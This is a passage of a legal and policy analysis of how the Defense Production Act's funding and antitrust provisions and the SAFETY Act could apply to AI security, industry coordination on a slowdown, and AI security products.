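The Pentagon's better argument is that section 303 lets the President "make provision" for developing production capabilities without specifying how. Agencies have long used that flexibility to give grants, which section 303 doesn't mention either. The Hudson Institute counted 28 grants in fiscal year 2025 and no use of the Act's other financial tools. It would be strange if the government could give a company $400 million but couldn't ask for shares in return. Still, owning shares gives the government an interest in the business that can last years longer than a grant, so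 Congress might reasonably want to authorize share purchases itself. A Senate defense panel has proposed guardrails, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026).

Duffey defended equity by arguing that taxpayers can recover an investment but not a grant, and that companies put in more of their own money. He also said of the Pentagon's stakes, "We are not pursuing control."

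A shareholder without control can't do much about security. The government could negotiate for additional rights, such as the right to inspect the company's data centers, but it could put the same rights in a loan agreement. Ownership would also give the government a reason to be lenient. If it held a tenth of a frontier developer, delaying an unsafe model would reduce the value of its own shares.

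### Which security purchases would qualify?

Title III suits security better than Title I in one respect. Section 303 lets the government "create, maintain, protect, expand, or restore" essential industrial capabilities, and section 302 allows loans for the "protection" of capacity. An official could fairly argue that protecting a chip factory or a data center includes keeping saboteurs out. Preventing theft is again harder to justify than preventing sabotage, but easier than under Title I.

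Tamper-resistant chips are the best candidate for government funding. Such a chip might erase its encryption keys when someone opens the case, so that a thief can't read the model weights on a stolen server. Radiation-hardened electronics, which keep working in conditions that would ruin ordinary chips, are a useful precedent. In 2002 Congress let the government spend up to $106 million to address a shortage of them, and in 2003 it raised the limit to $200 million, according to the U.S. Code.

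The main obstacle is where companies make the chips. Title III money can go only to domestic sources, which the U.S. Code defines as businesses that do substantially all of the contract work in the United States or Canada, or in some cases Australia or Britain, and buy substantially all their components from similar businesses. A chip designed in California and manufactured in Taiwan wouldn't qualify. The government could instead help an American factory add the tamper protection, or help build a new factory, which would take much longer.

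GAO found that companies have paid about 28 percent of the cost of the Pentagon's Title III investments. If the factory needs $80 million of equipment, the company would pay $22.4 million at that rate and the government would pay $57.6 million. Because the government's share exceeds $50 million, the project would need a waiver or an Act of Congress. For AI computing itself, $50 million is a small sum, since it would buy fewer than 1,700 chips at $30,000 each.

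Funding for hardened data centers is harder to justify under the Defense Production Act. Section 302 expressly allows loans to "providers of critical infrastructure," and section 303 lets the government pay to modify private facilities. But the government can make a loan only if private lenders won't offer reasonable terms, which a large cloud company would struggle to show. Officials would also have trouble finding that such a company couldn't pay for its own security. A small firm that makes secure server hardware is a more plausible borrower.

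Defensive software formally qualifies for support under section 303, because it can count as a product and the section covers moving emerging technologies quickly from commercial research into defense use. But once a program exists, anyone with a license can copy it at almost no cost, so there is no shortage for the government to fix. The government would do better to pay for a program that nobody has written yet. For instance, it could commit to buying a tool that reliably detects doctored training data, and pay only if someone delivers one.

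Such commitments worked well for Covid vaccines, where they encouraged companies to build capacity before regulators approved the products. The Hudson Institute says the government has otherwise badly underused them, and a defense official told its researchers that "no one is letting us use it."

### Conditions on the money

The government can make purchases under section 303 and loans under section 302 on whatever "terms and conditions" the President considers necessary. An agency funding a data center could require the company to have two employees approve any copying of model weights and to allow unannounced inspections, and could demand its money back if the company broke these rules. These conditions would have a stronger legal basis than conditions attached to an allocation of chips under Title I, because the company would have agreed to them.

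A company can also turn the money down. A developer that spends billions on computing may not accept inspections in exchange for $40 million, and the careless developers that most need inspecting have the most reason to refuse. The government has more to offer when a developer needs something other than money. If a new transmission line would connect a data center two years sooner, the developer might accept strict conditions. But the utility would normally receive the award, so the developer would also have to sign the agreement for the conditions to bind it.

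Security conditions also need to be enforced for as long as the model weights are worth stealing, because a condition does little once nobody checks it. The Pentagon checks companies' progress every quarter during an award and monitors some of them for up to five years afterward, according to GAO. It has no consistent information after that.

### Why capacity is easier to buy than caution

An agency can count the 10,000 secure chips it pays for, but it is much harder to tell whether paying for better security has worked. A year with no known theft may mean that the defenses were good, that nobody tried to steal anything, or that nobody noticed a theft. Even if the government pays for secure storage for model weights, an employee may still copy them to a laptop.

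Demand is also a problem. GAO describes a company that received Title III money to make more swabs for Covid tests, then closed one of its plants in late 2023 because demand had dropped. A factory for tamper-resistant chips could also close if developers preferred cheaper chips and the government was the only steady customer. A rule requiring developers to use secure chips would create lasting demand, but Title III doesn't authorize one.

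Paying a developer to be slower or more selective is even further from the law's purpose. If officials wanted a company to delay releasing a model for three months of testing, they could buy the testing as a service, but they would struggle to describe the delay as an industrial resource in short supply. If the government regularly paid for caution, companies might also put off basic security until someone offered to fund it.

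Extra capacity can even increase the risk of theft. A subsidized data center gives a developer another place to keep copies of its weights, and more employees and contractors who might steal them.

### Who gets the money

Critics say Title III money follows political favor. Roll Call noted that the Energy Department announced its pipeline award shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, with Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican in a close race who backed the project. A Republican congressman facing a challenge attended the Virginia announcement. Vice President JD Vance promised DPA support for a Texas oil refinery while campaigning for the state's Republican Senate candidate.

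Grabow argues that administrations of both parties have used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to subsidize favored industries. Under President Biden, the Energy Department spent $250 million on electric heat pumps, and the Trump White House later called the use of the DPA for green energy products an abuse. A congressional staffer quoted by the Hudson Institute called the DPA and a related Pentagon program "slush funds."

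The administration answers that the projects serve national defense. The Department of Energy says in *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project to Receive Defense* (2026) that the Virginia work will strengthen grid reliability and infrastructure essential to defense. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the coal awards would strengthen energy security and supply chains. The department also says Congress provided the money for energy projects critical to national security, though Roll Call points out that budget rules kept lawmakers from writing that instruction into the law.

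The defense argument is stronger for some projects than for others. A second high-voltage link between two regions of Alaska would help power military bases, as the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Alaska Railbelt Transmission Project to Receive Defense Production Act* (2026) explains. The refinery announcement included no sum or detailed plan. The suspicious timing of the awards doesn't show that better projects lost out, because the department could have chosen good projects and announced them at convenient moments.

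Outsiders can't easily tell whether favoritism influenced an agency's choice of company. Since 2023, the Defense Production Act has required agencies to send Congress a justification and the financial terms within 30 days of each Title III action, but it doesn't require them to explain why they chose one applicant over another. The risk of favoritism is greater in AI than in energy because there are so few frontier developers. An administration could pay for one company's secure data center while excluding its closest rival from government work.

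## Can AI companies cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law?

AI companies can warn each other about hackers and agree on many security measures without special protection from antitrust law. They take a much bigger legal risk if they agree to hold back models or slow development. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) gives companies an antitrust defense, but only when they act under an agreement that the government has initiated, approved and actively supervised.

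### Why cooperation among rivals is risky

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements among competitors almost automatically, including most deals to fix prices or limit output. They judge the rest under the rule of reason, by comparing each agreement's harms and benefits to competition.

Sharing threat data usually carries little antitrust risk. A developer that discovers fake recruiters sending infected files to its engineers can warn its rivals without telling them anything about its prices or plans. The risk grows if the companies also discuss when each will release its next model, because a company that knows its rivals are months from a release has less reason to hurry.

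Agreeing to hold back a model is harder to defend. If two developers agree to spend three extra months testing any model that is good at hacking before releasing it, their customers wait for a product that competition might have brought sooner. An agreement to slow development looks even more like a limit on output.

An agreement between AI developers may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, so a defendant can't win by arguing that competition is harmful. Developers who argued that racing each other makes AI dangerous would face the same problem.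 They could reply that a dangerous model harms outsiders as well as customers, but this was also true of the dangerous buildings in the engineers' case.

Antitrust violations can be crimes, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If a court found that an illegal slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $20 each, the companies would owe $600 million.

Companies also have less official guidance than they used to. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines on collaboration among competitors in 2000, but the Biden administration withdrew them at the end of its term, according to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank. The agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026 and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's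 *The Prompt* (2026).

### The lawsuit over an AI slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI progress for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent all paid subscribers in the country, and argue that the companies illegally agreed to a slowdown that would make subscriptions less valuable.

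The plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability," but not to a company slowing down by itself or asking the government for regulation (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a global effort.

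The public evidence of an agreement looks thin. The plaintiffs have to prove that the companies made a commitment, and executives who agree that slower would be safer haven't necessarily made one. Altman's reply welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, which sounds more like support for regulation than a deal with rivals. The July statement was largely a request to the government, which companies may generally make together. But if the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs' lawyers may find private messages that go further. Meanwhile, the suit gives every company lawyer a reason to keep executives out of conversations about slowing down.

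### How section 708 works

Section 708 of the DPA provides for voluntary agreements. The FTC describes it as a limited antitrust exemption for agreements that solve production and distribution problems, such as one to make ships available to the Pentagon in a military emergency. No other part of the Act gives companies a defense to antitrust claims, so a developer can't use a rated order to excuse a deal with a competitor.

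The U.S. Code sets out the process in detail:

1. **Finding.** The President finds that current conditions could directly threaten the national defense or the programs that prepare for it.
2. **Sponsor.** The President can delegate the work to an official whom the Senate has confirmed. The official must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before consulting companies, and needs the Attorney General's approval to start.
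3. **Rules.** The sponsoring official issues rules for developing and running agreements, again with the Attorney General's approval, after inviting public comment.
4. **Meetings.** The sponsor or a delegate chairs the meetings that draft the agreement, with representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC present. The public gets seven days' notice and may attend, unless the discussion falls under an exception such as classified information or trade secrets. The chair sends a full transcript to both antitrust agencies.
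5. **Approval.** The sponsor certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The Attorney General must find that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor doing without one could reasonably achieve its purpose, and must publish that finding.
6. **Plan of action.** The participants adopt documented methods for carrying out the agreement. A plan needs the same certification and finding as the agreement itself.
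7. **Operation.** Participants keep records that officials can inspect, and a federal employee attends their meetings. The participants must be "reasonably representative" of their industry.
8. **Expiry.** An agreement lasts five years unless the sponsor and the Attorney General renew their findings. Either can end or change it sooner, after consulting the other and the FTC.

For AI, the agreement might commit developers to protecting their model weights from foreign theft. The plan of action would specify how, such as by requiring two employees to approve every copy.

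Congress provided a faster route for emergencies. If something "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure" and the President personally determines that a specific agreement is necessary to meet the resulting defense needs, the sponsor can skip the initial consultation with the antitrust agencies. Sabotage of a vital data center might qualify, but the theft of model weights probably wouldn't. The Attorney General still has to approve the agreement before it takes effect.

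### What the defense covers

Section 708 gives a company a defense to civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws, but it doesn't stop anyone from suing. The company must prove that it followed the rules and the terms of the agreement, that it acted within the scope of an approved agreement or plan, and that the government actively supervised the arrangement. Companies also have a defense for what they do while developing an agreement, before it is approved.

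If a plan lets developers exchange reports of attempted theft, and two executives agree after a meeting not to cut subscription prices, the defense would cover the exchange of reports but not the price agreement. A company also loses the defense if the other side shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law.

A company sued for breach of contract also has a defense, but only if the main cause of the breach was action taken during an emergency to carry out an approved agreement. It must still limit the other party's losses as far as possible. The antitrust defense doesn't cover foreign competition law, so a developer with European customers would need separate legal advice before joining an agreement.

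### Medical supplies and munitions

In March 2020, President Trump delegated his section 708 powers for the pandemic to the health and homeland security secretaries. On August 17, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, published an agreement for making and distributing critical medical supplies. It let manufacturers and distributors work with the government on who needed supplies most and how to provide them. The agreement's first plan of action, for protective equipment such as masks, followed in December.

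FEMA therefore needed nearly five months to get an agreement, and longer to get a plan, even in an obvious emergency. That is much too slow to stop a hacker who is already copying model weights, but it is less of a problem for security standards that companies expect to use for years.

The June 2026 finding for munitions makers also concerns supply. President Trump cited "limited production capacity, fragile supply chains, long-lead dependencies, and related production bottlenecks," according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026). Solid rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems are among the scarcest parts.

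Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary of defense for industrial base policy, said the agreements would let suppliers discuss such problems and "essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). The process is stricter than his phrase suggests, since companies send transcripts to the Attorney General. The June memorandum only began the process, so a munitions agreement would still need the remaining approvals. Because the President based the finding on bottlenecks in munitions, officials would be wise to get a new one before using section 708 for AI.

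### Shared security standards

Section 708 suits AI security better than Title I does, because it no longer requires a supply problem. Until 2009, voluntary agreements had to help defend the country through preparedness programs and the expansion of production and supply. Congress replaced that language with "to help provide for the national defense." The section's heading still mentions "expansion of production capacity and supply," but a heading can do little to narrow the statute's text.

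An agreement on security standards could require participants to:

- tell each other and the government about attempted thefts within 24 hours
- limit the number of employees who can copy model weights
- check training data for tampering in a common way
- let outside inspectors test these controls every year

The President could reasonably find a threat to the national defense, especially if foreign spies had tried to steal a model that the military uses. Officials could supervise the agreement by inspecting the controls and attending meetings.

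If companies can already adopt most of these standards legally, the Attorney General could have trouble finding that the government can't achieve the same purpose without a section 708 agreement. The sponsor would need evidence that fear of lawsuits was preventing useful cooperation. The lawsuit over the slowdown might provide some, although it concerns a much riskier kind of cooperation.

Security standards can also hurt competitors. The largest developers could easily afford a requirement that costs $50 million a year, but it could put a startup out of business. Participants could make this worse by refusing to buy computing from any cloud company that didn't meet their standard. The Attorney General should ask whether a cheaper control would protect model weights equally well, and whether smaller developers helped to write the rules.

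### A joint pause

Suppose instead that five developers agreed not to start any training run above 10²⁷ operations for six months, while researchers worked on ways to control the models those runs would produce. Section 708 doesn't rule this out, but several of its requirements would be harder to meet.

| Requirement | Shared security standards | Joint pause |
|---|---|---|
| A possible direct threat to the national defense | Attempts to steal or sabotage models that the military uses | Evidence that the next models could enable attacks or escape control |
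| Help in providing for the national defense | Protects systems that defense depends on | Reduces one danger but may delay models the military wants |
| No less anticompetitive way to achieve the purpose | Existing law may already allow the cooperation | Better testing or separate pauses must be inadequate |
| Conduct within an approved agreement or plan | A list of controls | A limit on training runs, with start and end dates |
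| Active government supervision | Inspections of controls | Checks on large computing clusters |

The strongest argument that the Act doesn't cover a pause is that it exists to make industry produce more for defense. A developer could answer that Congress removed the reference to expanding supply from section 708, and that preventing a catastrophic cyberattack helps to provide for the national defense in any ordinary sense. The developer has the better argument on the text alone, but a court might still hesitate to read a law about wartime production as allowing an industry to stop producing.

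The requirement to consider alternatives helps the case for a joint pause in one way, because a company that fears losing customers may not be willing to pause alone. The July employee statement describes that pressure. But the Attorney General would also have to consider whether it would be enough to test models before release and let companies keep training.

To supervise the agreement, officials would need to know who is training what. They could collect this information under section 705, but a developer might split one large run into smaller ones or train abroad. Because the agreement is voluntary, a sixth developer or Chinese developers could also stay out and try to win the others' customers. If only the more cautious companies paused, the least cautious one might take the lead.

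### Do companies need a waiver?

Amodei wrote in his essay that, because of antitrust law, the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" among the companies, though it wouldn't need to take part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin giving the public more confidence in its safety.

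They may both be right, since they seem to have different kinds of cooperation in mind. OpenAI can already hire auditors and warn rivals about hackers. An agreement on how fast each company develops its models is much more likely to need protection from antitrust law. The view of Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, is closer to Altman's. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

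Section 708 isn't quite the waiver Amodei asked for, because it makes the government part of the companies' discussions. The executive branch also can't promise that nobody will sue. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, and the FTC can issue an advisory opinion, but neither would stop subscribers from suing.

This weakens the solution that most antitrust experts preferred in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). The Chamber asked its panel whether competitors who agree to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One suggested using a standard-setting organization. Another warned of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications."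 A third cited the engineers' case and objected that agencies have neither the mandate nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against safety. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

The experts' answers are anonymous and the Chamber doesn't tally them, so they are better evidence of the arguments than of how opinion in the profession is split. Their concern about exemptions is reasonable, but guidance alone wouldn't protect companies that agree to slow down from private suits for triple damages. Section 708 offers stronger protection, and its requirements address some of the experts' concerns about abuse.

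Officials have shown little interest in helping. In September, FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that request safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging," meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption they sought from Congress and regulators as broad, unlike the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the Washington Monthly.

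It is fair to suspect leading AI companies of self-interest if they support a pause, because a pause would protect them from being overtaken by each other, and perhaps by newcomers. Their safety concern may still be valid. The risk of self-interest is a reason to have officials present at the companies' discussions and to keep a transcript, both of which section 708 of the Defense Production Act already requires.

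Congress could also write its own exemption. Senators had at one point secured a narrow one for AI companies in the 2026 defense policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They promised internal controls and monitoring, independent audits and board oversight for frontier models. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes the accord as voluntary and "morally binding." Axios's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026)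 summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. The companies now have until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Boards are also due to complete reviews in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding."

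The accord doesn't give its signatories an antitrust defense. The President's signature can't replace the finding, the supervised drafting and the Attorney General's published approval that section 708 requires, and his June finding was about munitions. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), where oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their program to buy up surplus gasoline. The Court held that this gave them no immunity, because they hadn't followed the procedure Congress had set out for getting it.

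The signatories probably don't need a defense for what they have promised so far, because hiring an auditor or giving the board a safety report doesn't restrict what a company sells. The January standards could be riskier, depending on what they require. A common rule on who may access model weights would be fairly safe, but a rule that no company may release a model until its rivals' models have passed the same tests could delay products across the industry. If the companies want a rule like the second one, they should ask the President to start the section 708 process before they agree on it.

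## What does the SAFETY Act protect, and could it cover AI?

Section 708 gives companies a defense to antitrust claims but not to injury suits. The SAFETY Act limits some of those suits, but only for companies that sell approved security products, and only after an act of terrorism, not an accident. It can cover AI made to fight terrorism, such as a weapons scanner, but it doesn't fit a general-purpose model that terrorists misuse.

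### The problem Congress saw in 2002

After the September 11 attacks, a company might earn a few million dollars a year by selling bomb detectors to airports, but if a detector missed one bomb, victims could sue the company for billions. The company might sensibly decide to sell something else, even if its detectors would have caught nearly every bomb.

Congress didn't want fear of lawsuits to keep such products off the market, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006). It therefore moved part of the financial loss from sellers to victims, hoping that better protection would reduce the number of victims.

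### Designation

Designation, the lower level of approval, is open to products, services and software. Under the *Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (Department of Homeland Security, 2002), someone must have created, adapted or "procured" the technology "for the specific purpose" of fighting terrorism, whether by stopping, discouraging or spotting attacks or by limiting the harm they cause.

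The department then considers seven criteria:

- earlier use by the US government, or proven usefulness and effectiveness
- readiness for immediate use
- very large or unquantifiable potential liability
- a substantial likelihood that nobody will deploy the technology without protection
- the risk to the public if nobody deploys it
- the scientific studies that researchers can feasibly do on how far it reduces harm
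- effectiveness in defending against terrorism

An applicant doesn't have to meet all seven criteria, and officials can weigh them as they like. The fourth is therefore optional, although it comes closest to the reason Congress passed the law. A company that would have sold its product anyway can still get the protection, in which case future victims lose some of their rights without any gain in public security.

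A designated seller must carry liability insurance in an amount the department sets, and that amount is the most the seller can owe for all claims from one act of terrorism. The department can't require more than the world market reasonably offers, or so much that the premiums would unreasonably distort the product's price. If the seller lets the policy lapse, the cap stays the same, but the seller has to pay claims up to that amount itself.

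Victims must bring their claims in federal court, which applies the law of the state where the attack happened. They can't recover punitive damages or interest for the time before judgment. Only people with physical injuries can recover damages for pain and suffering, and each defendant pays only its own share of those damages. The court subtracts from the award whatever victims receive from other sources, such as health insurance or government benefits.

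The department reads the Act as allowing suits over an approved product only against its seller. Under this reading, neither an airport that used an approved scanner nor the company that supplied the scanner's parts could be sued over it. This limit isn't explicit in the Act. The department infers it from a sentence limiting the new federal claim to injuries "proximately caused by sellers," and from the worry that victims would otherwise sue the seller's suppliers and customers.

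### Certification

Certification adds a presumption that the government contractor defense applies. Courts created this defense for companies that build equipment to the government's design. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the defense could defeat a claim that a military helicopter was defectively designed.

The SAFETY Act makes the defense much easier to get. A certified seller doesn't have to follow government specifications or sell to the government, so a scanner in a privately owned stadium can qualify. To certify a technology, the department reviews its design and must find that it will perform as intended, matches the seller's specifications and is safe to use. The seller has to provide safety and hazard analyses.

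A victim can overcome the presumption only with evidence that the seller acted fraudulently or with willful misconduct when submitting information to the department during the review. The department's rules are stricter and require clear and convincing evidence of a "knowing and deliberate intent to deceive." A seller that carelessly overstated how many weapons its scanner finds would keep the defense. A seller that discovered a serious flaw a year after certification and told nobody would apparently keep it too, because the exception covers only what the seller submitted during the review.

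### Applying for approval

An applicant sends the Department of Homeland Security a description of the technology, evidence that it works and details of its insurance. For a detector, the department's *FAQs* ask for figures such as the probability of detection and the false alarm rate, measured in a realistic environment. An applicant that knows of no scientific studies can still succeed if it has other evidence.

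The department has 30 days to decide whether the application is complete. It then has 90 days to approve the application, deny it or ask for more information, and it can extend that deadline by 45 days without giving a reason. Reviewers may consult outside experts or order their own tests, but they don't have to. There is no formal hearing, and applicants can't appeal, though the department may choose to reconsider its decision.

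A designation lasts five to eight years, usually five. Anything sold during that time stays protected indefinitely. The department can also grant a temporary designation to a product that is still being tested, normally for up to three years, and can withdraw that designation at any time. A temporary designation would suit a new AI product with little record of real-world use.

AI products also change more often than metal detectors. A company might retrain its scanner's software every month on new images of weapons. Under the rules, which the eCFR still listed in June 2026, the seller must notify the department only if a change takes the product outside the description in its approval. If the department doesn't respond within 60 days, the change counts as approved. This is convenient for sellers, but the version in use may differ a lot from the one officials reviewed. The department could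 reduce this problem by including minimum detection rates in the description, so that an update that took the scanner below those rates would need a new review.

The department approved technologies slowly at first, designating six in the program's first 16 months and 68 in the next 14. The Nevada Independent's *Liability and an obscure law* puts total approvals at more than a thousand by 2018, and *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act* (Ramish, Bolinger and Dickinson, 2026) puts them in the thousands by January 2026.

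### What counts as an act of terrorism

None of this protection applies unless there has been an "act of terrorism." The Act defines one as "any act that the Secretary determines meets the requirements," and lists three:

1. The act is unlawful.
2. It harms a person, property or entity in the United States. (American ships and airliners count wherever they are.)
3. It involves the use or attempted use of a weapon or some other means "designed or intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss," with American citizens or institutions as the victims.

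The definition doesn't mention politics, religion or ideology. The department counts financial harm. It also counts an attack launched from abroad if the damage occurs in the United States, partly because it is often hard to say where a cyberattack took place. A hacker overseas who wiped American banks' records could therefore commit an act of terrorism under this law without injuring anyone.

The Secretary of Homeland Security must personally determine whether an attack was an act of terrorism, although the rules let an under secretary handle everything else in the program. The Act sets no deadline for the decision and doesn't describe how victims or sellers can ask for one. A company may therefore pay for insurance and go through the review, then find after an attack that its protection depends on a politician who may be reluctant, or too eager, to call the attack terrorism.

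### The Las Vegas shooting

On October 1, 2017, a gunman fired on an outdoor concert from a room at the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas, killing 58 people and injuring more than 850. MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel and the concert grounds, faced actual or threatened claims from more than 2,500 people. In July 2018 it sued over a thousand of them in eight states. It asked only for a ruling that the SAFETY Act protected it, not for money. The Act had never been tested in court, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuits against Vegas shooting victims may hinge on Department of Homeland Security* (2018).

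MGM had no approval of its own, so its complaint relied on Contemporary Services Corporation, the certified company that provided security at the concert (MGM Resorts International, 2018). MGM argued that the victims' claims involved concert security, that claims over a certified service can be brought only against its seller, and that MGM was not the seller. It added that the shooting met all three requirements for an act of terrorism, and that a court could find this without a determination by the Secretary.

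If MGM had won on every point, the victims might have recovered nothing from either company. They couldn't have sued MGM, and Contemporary Services could have used the presumed defense that comes with certification.

MGM was right that the definition requires no ideological motive, which mattered because nobody had found one for the shooting. Its claim that a court could decide whether the shooting qualified is much weaker, since the definition covers only acts that "the Secretary determines" meet the requirements. The department stated in a posted notice that the Secretary had this authority and had not made a determination about the shooting. Pashkoff (2018), in *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism*, read the notice as a sign that the government disagreed with MGM. Dismas Locaria, a lawyer who specializes in the Act, told The Nevada Independent that MGM's position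 "probably runs afoul of the statute and regulations."

Robert Rabin, an expert on injury law at Stanford, doubted that the protection covered MGM. He imagined a stadium with an approved security firm, where a separate drinks vendor sells a customer 20 beers and the customer then injures someone while driving drunk. It would be odd to protect the vendor because of the guards at the gate. The comparison weakens MGM's case about the hotel, where the gunman had carried in his weapons, but it applies less well to the concert grounds, where Contemporary Services was on duty.

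No judge decided these questions. MGM settled, and in September 2020 a Nevada judge approved $800 million for some 4,400 relatives and victims, according to the Associated Press' *Court OK's $800M Settlement For MGM Resorts, Las Vegas Victims* (2020). JURIST's *MGM Resorts reach settlement with Las Vegas shooting victims* (2020) reports that MGM paid $49 million, its insurers paid $751 million, and the company admitted no liability. A law firm writing on JD Supra as the suits ended knew of no other case that used SAFETY Act certification as a defense.

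Lawyers who advise companies on the Act tend to describe the protection for customers as settled. Nixon Peabody's *DHS SAFETY Act key insights on compliance and application process* (2024), for instance, says that the immunity extends to companies that merely buy an approved technology. The department's rules also extend it to these buyers, but MGM's cases ended before a court could decide whether the rules are right. A stadium that buys an approved AI scanner should therefore keep its own insurance.

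### An example: $1 billion in claims

Suppose terrorists get a bomb past an AI scanner at a concert hall, and 1,000 people have valid claims of $1 million each against the company that sold the scanner. The company carries the $50 million of insurance that the department requires.

| Situation | Most the seller owes | Paid by the insurer | Paid by the seller | Average per victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
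| No approval | $1 billion, plus any punitive damages | $50 million | $950 million | $1 million |
| Designation | $50 million | $50 million | Nothing | $50,000 |
| Certification | Nothing, if the defense holds | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Either approval, but the Secretary declares no act of terrorism | $1 billion, plus any punitive damages | $50 million | $950 million | $1 million |

With designation, the victims receive $50 million of their $1 billion in claims. The government doesn't pay the other $950 million, because the Act limits what the seller owes but doesn't require anyone else to cover the rest. Victims can still sue the terrorists, but terrorists rarely have enough money to pay.

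Victims who proved that a certified seller had lied to the department would defeat the presumed defense. The seller's liability would probably still be capped at $50 million, however, because the Act mentions fraud only as a way to overcome the presumption.

The cap costs victims most when the seller is rich. If the scanner company had only $100 million in assets, its victims could not have collected more than $150 million, even without approval. A large AI company might be able to pay the full $1 billion, so the same cap would cost its victims far more.

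### AI weapons detectors

AI scanners fit the Act well, and the department has already approved some. One is Evolv Technology's Express system, which screens people as they walk into schools, stadiums and hospitals. The company's AI bag scanner, eXpedite, also received a designation in June 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026).

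A school is much more likely to suffer a stabbing than a terrorist attack, and it's unclear whether the Act could ever cover a stabbing. That depends partly on how to read the phrase "mass destruction, injury or other loss" in the third requirement. A knife intended to injure one person might meet the requirement if "mass" applies only to "destruction," but not if it also applies to "injury or other loss," which seems the more natural reading in a law about terrorism. In practice, the Secretary would be unlikely to declare an ordinary stabbing an act of terrorism, so a student could sue the scanner's seller as if the scanner had never been approved.

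### Software that defends networks

Network defense software can qualify too. The Act expressly includes information technology, and the rules include software development and studies of a system's vulnerabilities. Ramish and colleagues report that companies are seeking approval for more cybersecurity products as the risk of cyberterrorism grows.

The "specific purpose" requirement is hard to apply to cybersecurity because the same program usually blocks both terrorists and other attackers. Security Boulevard's *SAFETY Act* (2018) complains that virtually any cybersecurity product could fit, since nearly all of them aim to prevent the kind of harm the Act describes, but that reading makes "specific" almost meaningless. A tool that watches for attempts to take over a dam's controls has a much better claim to meeting the requirement than an email filter that happens to stop some terrorists'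 messages.

The type of attack matters as well:

- **Sabotage of a power grid** would meet the definition easily.
- **A ransomware attack on one company** is doubtful, because the hackers want a payment and may not intend mass loss.
- **The theft of model weights** fits worst. It is unlawful and causes financial harm, but copying a file isn't by itself a way of causing mass destruction or injury. If terrorists stole the weights to plan an attack and then carried it out, the attack could qualify, and the seller of the software that failed to stop the theft might be protected against claims from its victims.

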